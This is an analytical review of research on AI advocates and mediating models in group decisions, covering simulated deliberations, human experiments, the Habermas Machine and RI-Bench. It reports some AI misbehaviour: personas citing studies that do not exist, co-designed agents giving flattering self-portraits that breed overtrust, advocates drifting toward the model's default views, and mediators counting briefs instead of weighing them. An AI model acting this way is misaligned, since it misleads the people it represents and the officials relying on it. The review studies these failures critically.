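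Modular Pluralism also failed to carry over to medicine. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) tested it on VITAL, a collection of health dilemmas and survey questions. With six of the seven larger models, it covered fewer values than the plain model. Gemma-7B covered 38.60% of the listed values alone and 22.18% with the community comments. One reason may be that a model trained on partisan news has little to add about health dilemmas such as offering a donut to someone with coeliac disease.

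The paper's own system, EthosAgents, creates new personas for each case instead of using fixed communities, and it requires no extra model training. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, writes six personas, each with a name, core value, ethical framework, right or duty, emotion and stakeholder role. One might be a public health official who feels a duty to reduce harm across the population. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then comments as each persona, and the main model summarises, selects or averages as before.

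EthosAgents raised coverage from 32.41% to 44.27% when Qwen2.5-7B also served as the main model, but it still covered less than the plain model with Gemma-7B and ChatGPT. The result for Qwen2.5-14B is unclear because Zhong and colleagues report EthosAgents' coverage as 42.73% in one table and 25.50% in another, for what appears to be the same set-up. The plain model covered 31.29%, so EthosAgents did better by the first figure and worse by the second.

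Zhong and colleagues' comparison by human judges is also weak. Annotators, two of them co-authors, chose the more pluralistic answer from pairs of answers to 100 scenarios. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.378, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhong and colleagues attribute the low figure to the difficulty of the task. Feng and colleagues' five annotators agreed only somewhat more, at 0.468. If informed readers often disagree about which of two answers is more pluralistic, a modest lead in such a comparison is weak evidence of greater pluralism.

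### Agreement at the first opportunity

Anthis and colleagues wanted agents to negotiate over a single text, whereas a model that summarises comments can include every view without compromising on any of them. They built 368 personas by having a language model write life stories for people sampled from US demographic statistics. An agent interviewed each persona and then represented it in a group of five. The groups wrote three to ten rules for governing "AI swarms", large sets of AI agents that work together with little human direction.

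The Policy Writer could end a discussion at any round from 5 to 20 if it judged that another round would not change the policy. It ended all 1,000 discussions at round 5.

Anthis and colleagues conclude that the agents had already agreed. The prompts made that outcome likely by instructing the advocates to act in good faith, change their minds when the arguments warranted it, and feel free to express satisfaction once the draft had moved toward their priorities. The Policy Writer, not the advocates, decided when there was nothing left to change. The task also made agreement easier, because a list of up to ten rules has room for something from each of five advocates.

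To test whether representation made a difference, Anthis and colleagues had each persona judge its own group's policy and one from another group. The personas found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies and 69% of the others'. They rated how well the policy represented their perspective at 4.65 out of 5 for their own group and 3.97 for the other. Having an advocate helped, but most personas would have got their favourite rule even from a discussion in which nobody represented them.

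The policies were very similar, and 916 of the 1,000 required human approval for some kind of action. Only 35 protected an agent that reports a problem, and 10 penalised deliberately false reports or sabotage. Real Americans might also agree widely about human approval, but the personas all came from a language model, so their agreement could equally reflect that model's tendencies.

### What gives an advocate influence over a budget

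Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to the budget task, in which one priority can gain only if another loses. Each group of five agents discussed one of six AI policy topics. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data. The researchers started 6,000 deliberations and excluded 53 in which models refused to discuss biological research, leaving 5,947.

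The measure of a persona's influence is the similarity, out of 100, between the budget it wanted before the discussion and the group's final budget. The shortfall from 100, called the total variation distance, is the percentage of the money that would have to move to turn one budget into the other. If a persona wants a split of 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent, a final budget of 30, 30, 20 and 20 scores 80. A more forceful advocate might have obtained 35, 30, 20 and 15, which scores 85.

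An advocate gained influence by writing longer messages, cooperating less, stating its persona's preferred percentages and speaking later in each round. Asking advocates to use logic and evidence instead of simple or emotional appeals had no significant effect.

Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,000 deliberations in which every advocate used one of Google's Gemini models, and the same five factors mattered. The final budget's similarity to what a persona wanted averaged 74.99 points when the group included that persona's advocate and 68.77 when it didn't, a difference of about 6.2 points. Each extra ten words per message added 0.36 points, so the longest messages tested (about 100 words) raised similarity by about 3.4 points over the shortest (about 5 words). Moving from the most cooperative setting to the least raised it by about 3.1 points. Each of these gains was about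 half the gain from having an advocate.

Stating percentages added 2.45 points, and speaking fifth instead of first added 1.75. Some earlier studies of agents negotiating without a mediator found an advantage for the first speaker, so the order effect may depend on the procedure. Here the Policy Writer drafted immediately after the last message in each round. Its instructions also required it to change at least one priority by ten percentage points or more in most revisions, which could have given recent requests more weight.

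Exaggeration helped advocates less than one would expect from the weighted sum in the city's example. Some advocates had instructions to wait for the first draft and then ask for far more than their persona wanted. For example, if the persona wanted 60% for a priority and the draft gave it 40%, the advocate might ask for 100%. These advocates did better than those that gave no numbers. In the main experiment, however, advocates that gave honest numbers did better still, and in the Gemini repeat the results of honest and exaggerating advocates did not differ significantly.

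This is some evidence that a mediating model can discount extreme demands, which a fixed formula can't do. The evidence is limited, however, because honest advocates could state their numbers from the start, while exaggerators had to wait. The researchers also assigned instructions to each agent separately, so few groups would have consisted entirely of exaggerators, and the result provides little evidence about what happens when everyone exaggerates.

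The underlying model also mattered. Of the five models in the main experiment, Claude-Opus-5 gave advocates the most influence and Mistral-Large the least, while GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 didn't differ significantly from one another. The Gemini models spanned only 1.28 points, with the most capable, Gemini-3.1-Pro, at the top. If each group in the city brought its own advocate, a group that could afford a better model might get a somewhat better result.

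A city could give every group the same model, limit the length of messages and rotate the speaking order, but stubbornness is harder to equalise. Anthis and colleagues point out that some people have more detailed and assertive views for good reason, so a procedure that removed the effect of forcefulness altogether could also hide how much an issue matters to someone. They suggest speaking budgets, such as ten messages that an advocate can use at any point, but haven't tested them. All their results come from one mediating model, Gemini-3.6-Flash, and another model might respond differently to length or firmness.

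### Debating with a biased opponent

In their hospital triage experiment, Chaki and colleagues ran 600 debates, with 50 groups of patients and six ethical frameworks for the first agent. The second agent had either no assigned framework or instructions to discriminate by race, age, sex and income. They scored each allocation by the share of each patient's needs that it met. Any amount above zero counted as meeting a need, so one hour of nursing scored the same as twelve.

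When the first agent followed John Rawls's principle of helping the worst-off, its final allocations met an average of 67% of the worst-off patient's needs in debates with the unassigned opponent and 59% in debates with the biased one, so it apparently made some concessions to the biased agent. The biased agent's own final allocations met only 6% of that patient's needs, compared with 50% when it debated an agent that followed prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for disadvantaged people.

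That difference suggests that some opponents restrain a biased agent much better than others. But the main results contain no scores for the biased agent working alone, so they don't show how much debate changed it. They also list the two agents' final allocations separately. Testing the claim that the joint allocation can be fairer than either agent's own would require comparing scores for the first proposals with scores for the joint result.

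As a negative example, Chaki and colleagues describe in full one debate that got worse as it went on. The hospital had 45 units of one medicine, and both opening proposals stayed within that limit. The agents soon agreed on who should get intensive-care beds, the ventilator and surgery. They then kept adding medicine for some patients without taking enough from others, and their final allocations used 50 and 53 units. The share of needs met for the worst-off patient fell from 50% in the first agent's opening proposal to 25%. The paper's statistical tests exclude impossible allocations, so they don't measure how often such failures happen.

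A short conventional program, or a person at a checkpoint, could have added up the units after each round and rejected both allocations. The two agents had nearly agreed with each other, but neither corrected the error they shared.

### Drift and sameness

A debate can also end in agreement because the advocates have stopped representing their assigned positions. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld et al., 2024), cited by Anthis and colleagues, found that agents with opposed political positions drifted toward the underlying model's own views as a debate went on. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), which they also cite, found that interacting agents developed collective biases that none of them showed individually. Testing each advocate alone before a deliberation could therefore miss these biases.

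Advocates can drift toward the position their underlying model would choose by default, and this is easy to mistake for persuasion. Suppose one advocate argues for spending 20% of a budget on a priority, another argues for 80%, and the same model without an assigned position would choose 70%. If the two bargain evenly, they might settle near 50%. If both drift, they end near 70%, and the mediating model receives a consensus that neither principal asked for. Researchers can distinguish drift from persuasion by repeating the debate with different starting positions. If the advocates start at 10% and 40% and still finish near 70%, the arguments made for the principals had little effect on the outcome.

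Chaki and colleagues see a similar tendency in their results, and conclude that the models lean toward prioritarianism even when instructed otherwise. In debates with the unassigned opponent, agents instructed to be prioritarian scored 5.54 on the measure designed for utilitarians, who want to maximise total benefit, while agents instructed to be utilitarian scored 5.17, and the prioritarian agents beat the Rawlsian agents on the welfare of the worst-off patient. The scoring could also explain these results. An agent that tries to help disadvantaged patients may spread small amounts widely, which raises its score on every measure that counts any positive amount as a need met. Either way, instructing an agent to follow a framework did not reliably produce the allocation that best served that framework.

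Some changes of position do follow from an argument. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a system in which six AI personas with different moral or professional outlooks debate a policy and then vote. Its developer ran two debates on how to ration ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. For the second, the developer kept four personas and replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a Kantian and a legal specialist.

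Both panels chose the same policy by four votes to two. It ranked patients by prognosis and broke ties by lottery, slightly favouring people from deprived areas and health service staff. Yet three of the four personas who sat on both panels voted differently the second time. A nurse and a consequentialist had first backed a policy that allowed doctors to withdraw a ventilator from one patient and give it to another. They switched to the lottery policy after the legal specialist warned that withdrawal might break UK law. The virtue ethicist switched from the lottery policy to one that ruled out withdrawal.

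Who gets an advocate can therefore change the reasons for a decision and who supports it, even if the decision stays the same. But each panel held only one debate, so some of the changes may be variation between runs of a language model. The personas also sometimes cited studies that don't exist, and a vote changed by an invented fact is no improvement. ADEPT keeps a full log, but someone has to check it to catch these errors.

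A more capable advocate may argue an assigned case well but still offer a narrow range of cases overall. When Zhong and colleagues used the larger DeepSeek-V3 to write the personas' comments, the final answers covered fewer values with four of the seven main models. But the comments often expressed a requested value better. With ChatGPT as the main model, accuracy on steerable opinion questions rose from 49.87% to 73.95%.

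Designers could base each advocate on a different model to reduce shared blind spots, but Anthis and colleagues' experiment shows that some groups would then get a more influential advocate than others. Giving every group the same model removes that advantage but makes shared errors more likely.

### Advocacy or extra computation?

Systems with several agents could give better answers even if partisanship contributes nothing, because they use more computation and often have more information. Producing six comments and a summary takes at least seven runs of a model, compared with one for a plain answer. Feng and colleagues' community models were trained on extra news and social media, and the personas in EthosAgents came from DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger than the Qwen2.5-7B model they helped.

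EthosAgents offers some evidence on this, because Zhong and colleagues varied the number of personas. With Qwen2.5-7B as the main model, coverage was as follows:

| Set-up | Values covered |
|---|---|
| Plain model | 32.41% |
| One persona | 38.01% |
| Two personas | 40.38% |
| Three personas | 43.70% |
| Six personas | 44.27% |

Almost half of the total gain came from a single persona, which can't represent a conflict between views. The last three personas together added about half a percentage point. The level of detail in the descriptions mattered at least as much as the number of personas. When Zhong and colleagues described the personas with three attributes instead of six, coverage fell to 36.35%, below the coverage with one fully described persona. Much of the improvement seems to come from the richer prompt.

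*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) is a software library in which AI agents with personas, some drawn from a US election survey, exchange views under rules that the user sets. A moderator can then summarise the discussion. In three randomised experiments, Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues used simulated focus groups of liberals or conservatives to write texts for those audiences. Online participants from the intended audience preferred the focus group's text to a single model's immediate answer in 75% of trials.

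The simulated focus groups also did better than "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a single model reasons step by step before answering, so extra reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the whole benefit. But the agents also had personas that gave them information about the audience, and the group discussion may have used more computation than chain-of-thought prompting. The task was also different from making a recommendation for the vacant site, which has to settle a conflict between several sides rather than appeal to one, such as conservatives.

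A fairer test would give one model the same information and the same amount of computation as the whole group. The model could write six neutral drafts, criticise them and merge them into one. Suppose, for illustration, that a single quick answer covers 30% of the relevant values, the merged drafts cover 40%, and a system with six advocates covers 42%. Advocacy would then account for 2 points of the 12-point gain, and the other 10 would come from extra work that a single model can also do.

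Chaki and colleagues describe a useful control, debates in which neither agent had an ethical framework. Comparing these with the other debates would separate the effect of opposed positions from the effect of three rounds of discussion, but the main results don't include the control's scores. Anthis and colleagues ran no single-model baseline in their two agent-only experiments, but included one in a later study with 746 people.

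Such a test should also measure more than coverage. If a single model settles on one answer early and then collects support for it, evidence against that answer should affect its recommendation less than it would affect that of a system with advocates. Researchers could add the same strong objection to both systems' inputs and compare how often each changes its recommendation.

### What simulated principals cannot show

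Some findings from these simulations don't depend on realistic personas. When longer messages change a budget even though the persona's wishes stay the same, the procedure has a flaw that could also affect real people. The size of the effect might differ, but a city would have reason to limit message length before inviting participants. Favourable findings need more caution. Anthis and colleagues write that they don't intend their simulations as accurate forecasts of human behaviour and that their personas probably don't match any particular population.

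In the budget experiment, a model produced each persona's preferred budget after seeing the persona's interview, so an advocate that read the transcript carefully had nearly everything it needed. A real resident near the vacant site may have concerns that never come up in an interview, perhaps because the agent asked the wrong question or the resident didn't want to mention a dispute with a neighbour. Simulations like this therefore probably underestimate how often advocates misrepresent people.

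The personas' ratings can't measure perceived fairness either. A score of 4.65 out of 5 is a language model's judgement of how well a text fits a character sketch. The persona has nothing at stake, and it won't tire of reading drafts or resent being overruled. It also won't learn that stubborn advocates do better and adjust its next instructions to match. Anthis and colleagues assigned those instructions at random, which is the right way to measure their effects but doesn't show which instructions people would choose.

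The agent-only experiments also left out checks by the principal. Anthis and colleagues instructed advocates not to accept or reject a proposal on a persona's behalf. But no persona saw the draft until the policy was final, so none could correct it as the school families do in the city's example.

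## Experiments with people represented by AI advocates

After their simulations, Anthis and colleagues ran an experiment in which a real person replaced one of the five personas in each group. They preregistered their hypotheses and measures before collecting any data. Participants came from Prolific, an online research panel, with quotas that matched the US population by age, gender, race and ethnicity, and political affiliation. Of the 814 people who finished, the researchers excluded 68 who failed an attention check, leaving 746.

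### Three ways to take part

Each participant went through three processes in random order. Each process used the budget task from the simulations with a different topic, such as deepfakes or AI in education.

In Direct Discussion, the participant debated with AI personas. In the second process, an advocate interviewed the participant and then took their place in a similar discussion. In the third, the single-model baseline, the Policy Writer worked alone from interviews. The Policy Writer produced three drafts of the budget in every process, so none benefited from extra revisions.

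The advocate saved participants very little work, because the interview called for three replies and Direct Discussion called for three messages. An advocate saves effort if it uses one interview in many discussions, or if it joins discussions that the person it represents couldn't follow. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment lacked some of these benefits, because the topics required neither technical training nor access to confidential information.

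The process with advocates also included only part of a hybrid design. It had a neutral mediating model, but participants couldn't correct their advocate after the interview, and no official approved or rejected the budget.

### How satisfied the participants were

At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with each process from 1 to 10. Direct Discussion averaged 7.6, the process with advocates 6.9 and the single-model baseline 6.1.

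Anthis and colleagues used three other measures. They asked participants three times during each process how much they liked it so far. After each process, participants answered six questions about satisfaction and five about procedural justice. The table shows how far the two other processes scored above the baseline in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

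| Measure | Advocates above baseline | Direct Discussion above baseline | Share of the gap closed by advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final comparison | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Liking during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Procedural justice | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The paper's headline claim is that advocates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the baseline and direct participation. That figure comes from the satisfaction questionnaire alone, where advocates closed 0.26 of a 0.38 gap. They closed about 58% in the final comparison, which participants completed after trying all three processes, and only 40% in the ratings given during the process. A fairer summary is that advocates closed between 40% and 68% of the gap, depending on the measure.

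The differences in the table are all statistically significant, so participants preferred advocates to this particular baseline. But some of that preference may come from the study's wording rather than from the advocacy. The advocate ended its interview by promising to do its best to represent the participant, while the Policy Writer, the single model in the baseline, ended with thanks. The final comparison then described the advocate as having "advocated for your views" and the single model as having reasoned "without any additional input", although the single model had interviewed the participant too.

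A stronger baseline would have let participants discuss the drafts with the single model. Anthis and colleagues asked them only to imagine and rate such a process. A city that wants satisfied residents should try this simpler option before building an advocate for each group.

### Whether the process seemed fair

Direct Discussion did not score significantly higher than advocates on procedural justice. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage ran from −0.01 to 0.12. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with an advantage of 0.12, as large as Direct Discussion's significant lead over advocates on the satisfaction questionnaire. The result suggests that using advocates reduces perceived fairness little, if at all, but it does not show that people see the two processes as equally fair.

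The five questions were whether the participant had influenced the outcome and whether the process was consistent, unbiased, accurately informed and ethical. Participants had seen each process only once, so they had little basis for judging its consistency, and they couldn't easily check the facts the agents used.

People who used AI more, viewed it more positively or were more conservative gave all three processes higher ratings. Those who saw their advocate as more humanlike more strongly preferred the advocate process to the other two. A friendlier, more human-sounding advocate might therefore raise satisfaction without representing anyone better.

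### Steamrolled advocates and lost agency

Participants generally agreed that their advocate had represented them accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't have said themselves. But these judgements explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between using an advocate and Direct Discussion. People seem to want something from taking part that an accurate representative doesn't provide.

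One participant reported having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another wanted more human involvement after the start. A checkpoint where principals correct the draft would address both complaints, but the experiment didn't include one. Direct participation was also difficult for some people, who found it hard to keep up with the AI agents.

Another participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Anthis and colleagues randomly assigned each advocate a level of cooperativeness, and people with less cooperative advocates more strongly preferred being represented to speaking for themselves. In the simulations, less cooperative advocates also gained more influence over the budget. Each principal therefore has two reasons to choose a less cooperative advocate, even if a discussion among five such advocates would serve everyone badly.

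Participants worried most that people would manipulate the process, and about 80% were moderately or extremely worried about this. Their next biggest worries were bias, then a loss of diversity in the views expressed. Participants were also excited about the benefits, most of all about advocates that could handle technical discussions.

Taking part also changed people's own views. Between the surveys before and after each process, participants' preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points in Direct Discussion and 13.9 with advocates. Some of this movement would probably occur if people answered the same question twice, but the difference between the two processes was significant, so people who argued for themselves reconsidered somewhat more. An advocate that faithfully repeats an interview may defend a position that the person it represents would have given up during the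 discussion.

### What the experiment can say about a real decision

The other four members of every group were AI personas, so the 7.6 rating for Direct Discussion is for a conversation with chatbots. Anthis and colleagues also asked participants to compare being represented by an advocate with a discussion among humans. Opinion was evenly split, but participants had not experienced a human discussion in the study. Residents, traders and school families who met in person might form relationships that make a compromise easier, or they might quarrel in ways that AI personas don't.

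The decisions also had no real consequences. No one was going to spend the budgets, and a participant who lost an argument about deepfakes had no reason to appeal. People may be much less forgiving of an advocate if they lose a park because of it.

People can also be highly satisfied with a bad decision. Anthis and colleagues say that their simple budget task makes it difficult to identify changes in the groups' outcomes, so the satisfaction ratings don't show whether advocates led to better budgets than the single model did. For the same reason, the study can't show whether advocacy improves the result by more than the extra computation alone would, which the simulations also left open.

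All eight authors list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and a Google model, Gemini-3.6-Flash, ran the advocates and the Policy Writer. Preregistration limits how far researchers can adjust an analysis to get a desired result, but it doesn't protect against a weak baseline, because researchers design the baseline before they register the study. An independent group should repeat the experiment using a baseline in which a single model also discusses its drafts.

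### The Habermas Machine, a mediator without advocates

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments spoke for themselves throughout. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues reported results from 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants worked in groups of up to five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

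*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a review by some of the same researchers, explains how the system works. Each person first writes a short opinion. One language model turns the opinions into perhaps 32 candidate group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings. The people then rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system drafts revised statements in response, and the group ranks those too. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

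This system has a mediating model, an aggregation rule and repeated checks by participants, but no advocates. The second model briefly stands in for each participant when it predicts their rankings. A wrong prediction does limited damage because participants rank the leading statements themselves, but it can still keep a good statement off the list they see. Tessler and colleagues credit this simulated election, more than the drafting, with producing the statements that participants endorsed most.

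Participants preferred the AI statements to those written by people acting as mediator, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Discussions without a mediator did not reduce disagreement, according to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, a summary of the experiments from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

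These findings don't show whether people would prefer the Habermas Machine to a system with advocates. Its developers compared it with human mediators, while Anthis and colleagues compared advocates with a single model and with direct participation. Direct Discussion is the closest thing to a link between the two studies, and its higher ratings suggest that people like to speak for themselves when they have time.

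Tessler and colleagues also stress that the system looks for common ground and isn't meant to produce binding policy. In the city's case, it might produce a statement that everyone wants quiet evenings and somewhere safe for children to go after school. The head of planning would still have to choose among the park, the market and the centre.

### How the Habermas Machine treats minorities

The developers measured how much majority and minority opinions influenced the group statement. They converted the texts into strings of numbers that reflect their meaning, then checked how close the statement was to each opinion. In the first statements, each side's influence was proportional to its size. If four people favoured lowering the voting age and one opposed it, the opponent's view had about one fifth of the influence. In the statements revised after the round of criticism, minorities had more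 than their proportional influence.

A likely reason is that people who already agree with a draft have little to criticise, so most of the new text comes from those who disagree. The revised statements still won more approval than the first ones, which suggests that majorities didn't much mind. According to Harvard's summary, AI and human statements did not differ significantly in whether they included the minority position, so the extra weight given to minorities does not mean that a human mediator would have left them out.

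Proportional weight isn't obviously the right goal. The school families make up 25% of the people affected by the city's choice, but a draft that gave their childcare problem a quarter of the weight might still neglect the most urgent need. Tessler and colleagues note that designers can change the aggregation rule to amplify minorities deliberately. That would be easier to defend than accidentally favoring whoever writes the most criticism, which opponents of any draft could learn to exploit.

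The system also depends on predicting everyone's preferences equally well. Language models may be less accurate at understanding people who write in non-standard English, which would make the votes simulated for them less reliable. An advocate that interviews such a person could ask them to clarify, but it might misunderstand the answer too. Tessler and colleagues recommend letting participants see and correct the predictions about them.

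The participants never talk to one another, and the review acknowledges that this loses some of the trust and empathy that can develop when people meet in person. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the experiments' statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. This objection applies more strongly to AI advocates, because the people they represent don't even write the criticisms.

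### When a digital representative is good enough

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) offer a formal test of whether an agent can stand in for a person. They model a group decision as an interaction between participants and a mechanism, such as a voting rule or a mediator. A digital representative passes if the mechanism produces an outcome equivalent to the one it would have produced had the person taken part.

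In symbols, let *f* be the mechanism, *b* what the person would have submitted, *r* what the representative submits, and *c* everyone else's submissions. The simplest version of the test is then:

*f*(*r*, *c*) = *f*(*b*, *c*)

An advocate doesn't have to match the person it represents word for word. In the city's example, the residents honestly scored plan B, the early-closing market with a clubroom, at 6. If their advocate mistakenly scores it at 7, the weighted sum still selects B and the advocate passes the test. If the advocate scores it at 4, B's total falls from 5.75 to 4.85, and the park wins with 5.10. Under the worst-off rule, B would still win despite that mistake, because its lowest score would be 4 and the other plans' lowest scores would still be 0. Whether an advocate is accurate enough therefore depends on the decision rule.

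Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned language models to represent people in a consensus-finding task and concluded that this was feasible. Their result dates back to at least 2023, since *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) cites a workshop version from that year. Today's models probably imitate people's writing better, but it is still difficult to test whether they represent someone accurately. People change their minds during a discussion, as the participants' shifting budgets showed, so the researcher has to know what the person would have thought after hearing everyone else.

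A simpler requirement is that the agent should know its principal's initial position. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, tested how well a model could predict people's positions for a teaching tool in which students draft policies and see how much support the model predicts. An AI interviewer spoke with 90 people in the United States about the minimum wage and whether companies should hire domestic applicants first. GPT-4.1 then predicted the interviewees' stances from the transcripts with an average accuracy of 82%.

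This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the interviews had covered the same policies on which the model then had to predict people's views. Its significance also depends on how divided the interviewees were. If 70% of them opposed a policy, a program that always guessed "oppose" would be right 70% of the time without reading anything. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of people represented. If each of the city's three advocates had an independent 82% chance of correctly reading its principal's view of a plan, all three would be right 55% of the time.

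### Overtrust in one's own agent

Principals could catch many of these errors by helping to write their advocate's instructions and testing the advocate before it spoke for them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) tried this with 12 people in the UK and found a possible drawback.

The agents answered questions about household energy, such as whether suppliers should be able to slow down the charging of electric cars. GPT-5 first wrote a description of each participant from a survey about their values, personality and home. In an online interview scheduled for an hour, the participant corrected the description, answered three test questions and then saw the agent's answers. If their answers differed substantially, the description was updated and the test was repeated. Later, the participants and their agents separately answered a new set of questions.

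Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. On the new questions, however, agents ranged from always taking the same side as their principal to almost never doing so. They did best where participants agreed with one another, which is where representing someone requires the least information about that individual.

The mistakes also followed a pattern. People sometimes chose "neither" when asked whether they supported or opposed a proposal, but the agents never did. When agents and the people they represented took opposite sides on slower charging during shortages of renewable power, the agent was always in favour and the person against. The people worried about needing their car urgently, while the agents cited benefits to the electricity grid.

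Corrections didn't always carry over to new questions. The agents kept supporting a social tariff, a cheaper rate for struggling households, until their descriptions explicitly included a preference for other kinds of help. After one such correction, an agent opposed a later proposal involving social tariffs, but its principal was neutral about it. The agent had applied the correction as a general rule, but the principal's view depended on the details.

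Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes. The tests usually ended well because participants could keep refining the agent until it agreed with them. People also tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions of themselves as accurate, which psychologists call the Barnum effect, and to like things they helped make. Some agents gave more socially concerned answers than their principals had, and the principals were happy to recognise themselves in them.

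Participants sometimes shifted their views toward their agent's. One who had opposed automated control of appliances read the agent's answer and decided that their real objection was to control by a third party. This may have been useful reflection, since few people have settled opinions about energy tariffs. In a hybrid design, though, this change would happen in private before the advocate filed its brief, and the other parties would see only that the principal fully endorsed it.

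The study is small, and Fell warns against using its figures to estimate how common these problems are. It had no comparison group that received a ready-made agent, so it can't show that taking part in the design caused the high trust. Some disagreements may reflect people answering differently on different days. The study is still a reason to doubt what participants in the larger experiment said about their advocates' accuracy, because they too relied on their own impressions.

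A better check is to ask principals about a new proposal before they see their advocate's answer. In the city, the school families would say what they thought of a clubroom inside the market, and their advocate would answer separately. If the answers differed, the families could correct the advocate before it negotiated on that point. Fell also suggests restricting agents to the kinds of question on which their answers have demonstrably matched the person's.

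### Shared errors in shareholder votes

In shareholder voting, errors too small for any principal to notice could change a result. Small investors may own shares in dozens of companies and have little time to study each resolution. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), Fulay, Demir and colleagues propose AI representatives that vote on their behalf. Voting requires less of an agent than negotiating over a vacant site, since the agent can vote for or against a resolution and a fixed rule then counts the shares.

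A mistake by one small investor's agent will almost never affect the outcome. The danger is a bias that many agents share because they run on the same model, such as the energy agents' readiness to support slower charging. Suppose small investors own 30% of a company, and a resolution would fail by 52% to 48% without such a bias. If the bias changes one in ten of the small investors' votes from "against" to "for", 3% of all shares switch sides and the resolution passes by 51% to 49%.

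No individual investor could detect this from their own agent's vote, which might well look reasonable. The company would have to ask a random sample of small investors how they would vote and compare their answers with their agents' votes. A city that used advocates in hundreds of decisions could run the same check, as long as it asked the principals before showing them what their advocates had said.

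## Tests of whether the mediating model uses what advocates give it

An accurate advocate helps its principal only if the mediating model uses what the advocate submits. Suppose the school families would accept a clubroom in the market if it has paid staff and stays open until six. Their advocate puts both conditions in the brief, but the model writes in its draft only that the families would accept a clubroom. Or suppose the residents and the traders each send a vague brief for the market, the families send a detailed one against it, and the model recommends the market because more briefs support it. In both cases, the families' advocate has lengthened the process without giving them any more representation.

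The head of planning could spot the missing conditions by comparing the draft with the brief. It is harder to tell whether the model weighed the arguments or only counted the briefs, because weighing them might also have led it to recommend the market.

### Changing one thing in the submissions

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, avoid this problem by holding a case fixed, changing one property of the submissions and checking how the output changes. They measure what they call role integrity, the degree to which a model in a senior role does what the role requires with the material its subordinates supply. Their benchmark, RI-Bench, tests whether the model weighs arguments, verifies claims and relays evidence along with its limits. They tested eight models across 12,392 runs.

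The test of weighing uses papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews and decisions. An AI "area chair" reads a paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, then recommends acceptance or rejection. An AI "program chair" reads the same files and the recommendation, then decides. Another model wrote the reviews in two styles. Specific reviews cite the paper's content, while generic ones could apply to almost any paper.

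In the control version, three specific reviews support the decision ICLR made and one generic review opposes it. In the adversarial version, three generic reviews oppose ICLR's decision and one specific review supports it. Both versions use the same paper and the same reply from its authors. A chair that counts reviews will change its decision between the two versions, while a chair that relies on the paper and the quality of the arguments has much less reason to.

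RI-Bench contains only part of a hybrid design. Its chairs resemble a mediating model, but the submissions are fixed texts, and it has no principals or human checkpoints.

### Three vague reviews against one detailed one

With only a job title and a task, the models followed the generic majority in 457 of 944 decisions, or 48%. The majority did not cause all of those decisions, because models that saw only the paper also went against ICLR's decision 31% of the time. The review package therefore accounts for about 17 of those 48 percentage points.

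Xie and colleagues also varied the reviews to see what the models responded to. Removing every numerical score lowered majority-following by only three points, so most of the effect came from the position the reviews argued for. When each side had the same number of reviews, the models did respond to detail. With two specific reviews against ICLR's decision and two generic ones for it, they took the specific side 51% of the time, compared with 31% when they saw only the paper. But larger majorities increasingly outweighed detail. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, the models sided with the generic reviews over a single specific one in 28% of decisions when there were two generic reviews, 53% when there were three and 62% when there were four.

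If a mediating model behaves the same way, a group could gain influence by splitting up. The residents might ask for separate advocates for tenants, owners and pensioners, even though all three want the park. The city could merge near-identical briefs before the model reads them, but it would have to distinguish a group with real internal disagreements from one that just wants more influence.

Three reviewers who agree may well be right, so a model that follows the majority isn't always making a mistake. In a small follow-up, two machine-learning specialists checked the reviews of four papers. Both found the lone reviewer's individual points accurate more often than those of one majority reviewer. Yet one specialist judged the majority side better grounded overall on all four papers, and the other on three. RI-Bench shows that the number of reviews influences the models' decisions, but it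 doesn't show that each of those decisions was worse. In the city's case, the number of people a plan suits is also a legitimate reason to favour it. The problem arises when the city tells everyone that the model will weigh reasons, but the model counts briefs instead.

A separate test used 119 papers on which reviewers had split three to one. It kept these real splits but moved the detailed reviews from the majority side to the minority side. This changed only 20 of 711 decisions. The models may have ignored the quality of the arguments, but they may also have based their decisions on the papers themselves, since the real majorities usually agreed with ICLR's decision.

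### False facts and missing caveats

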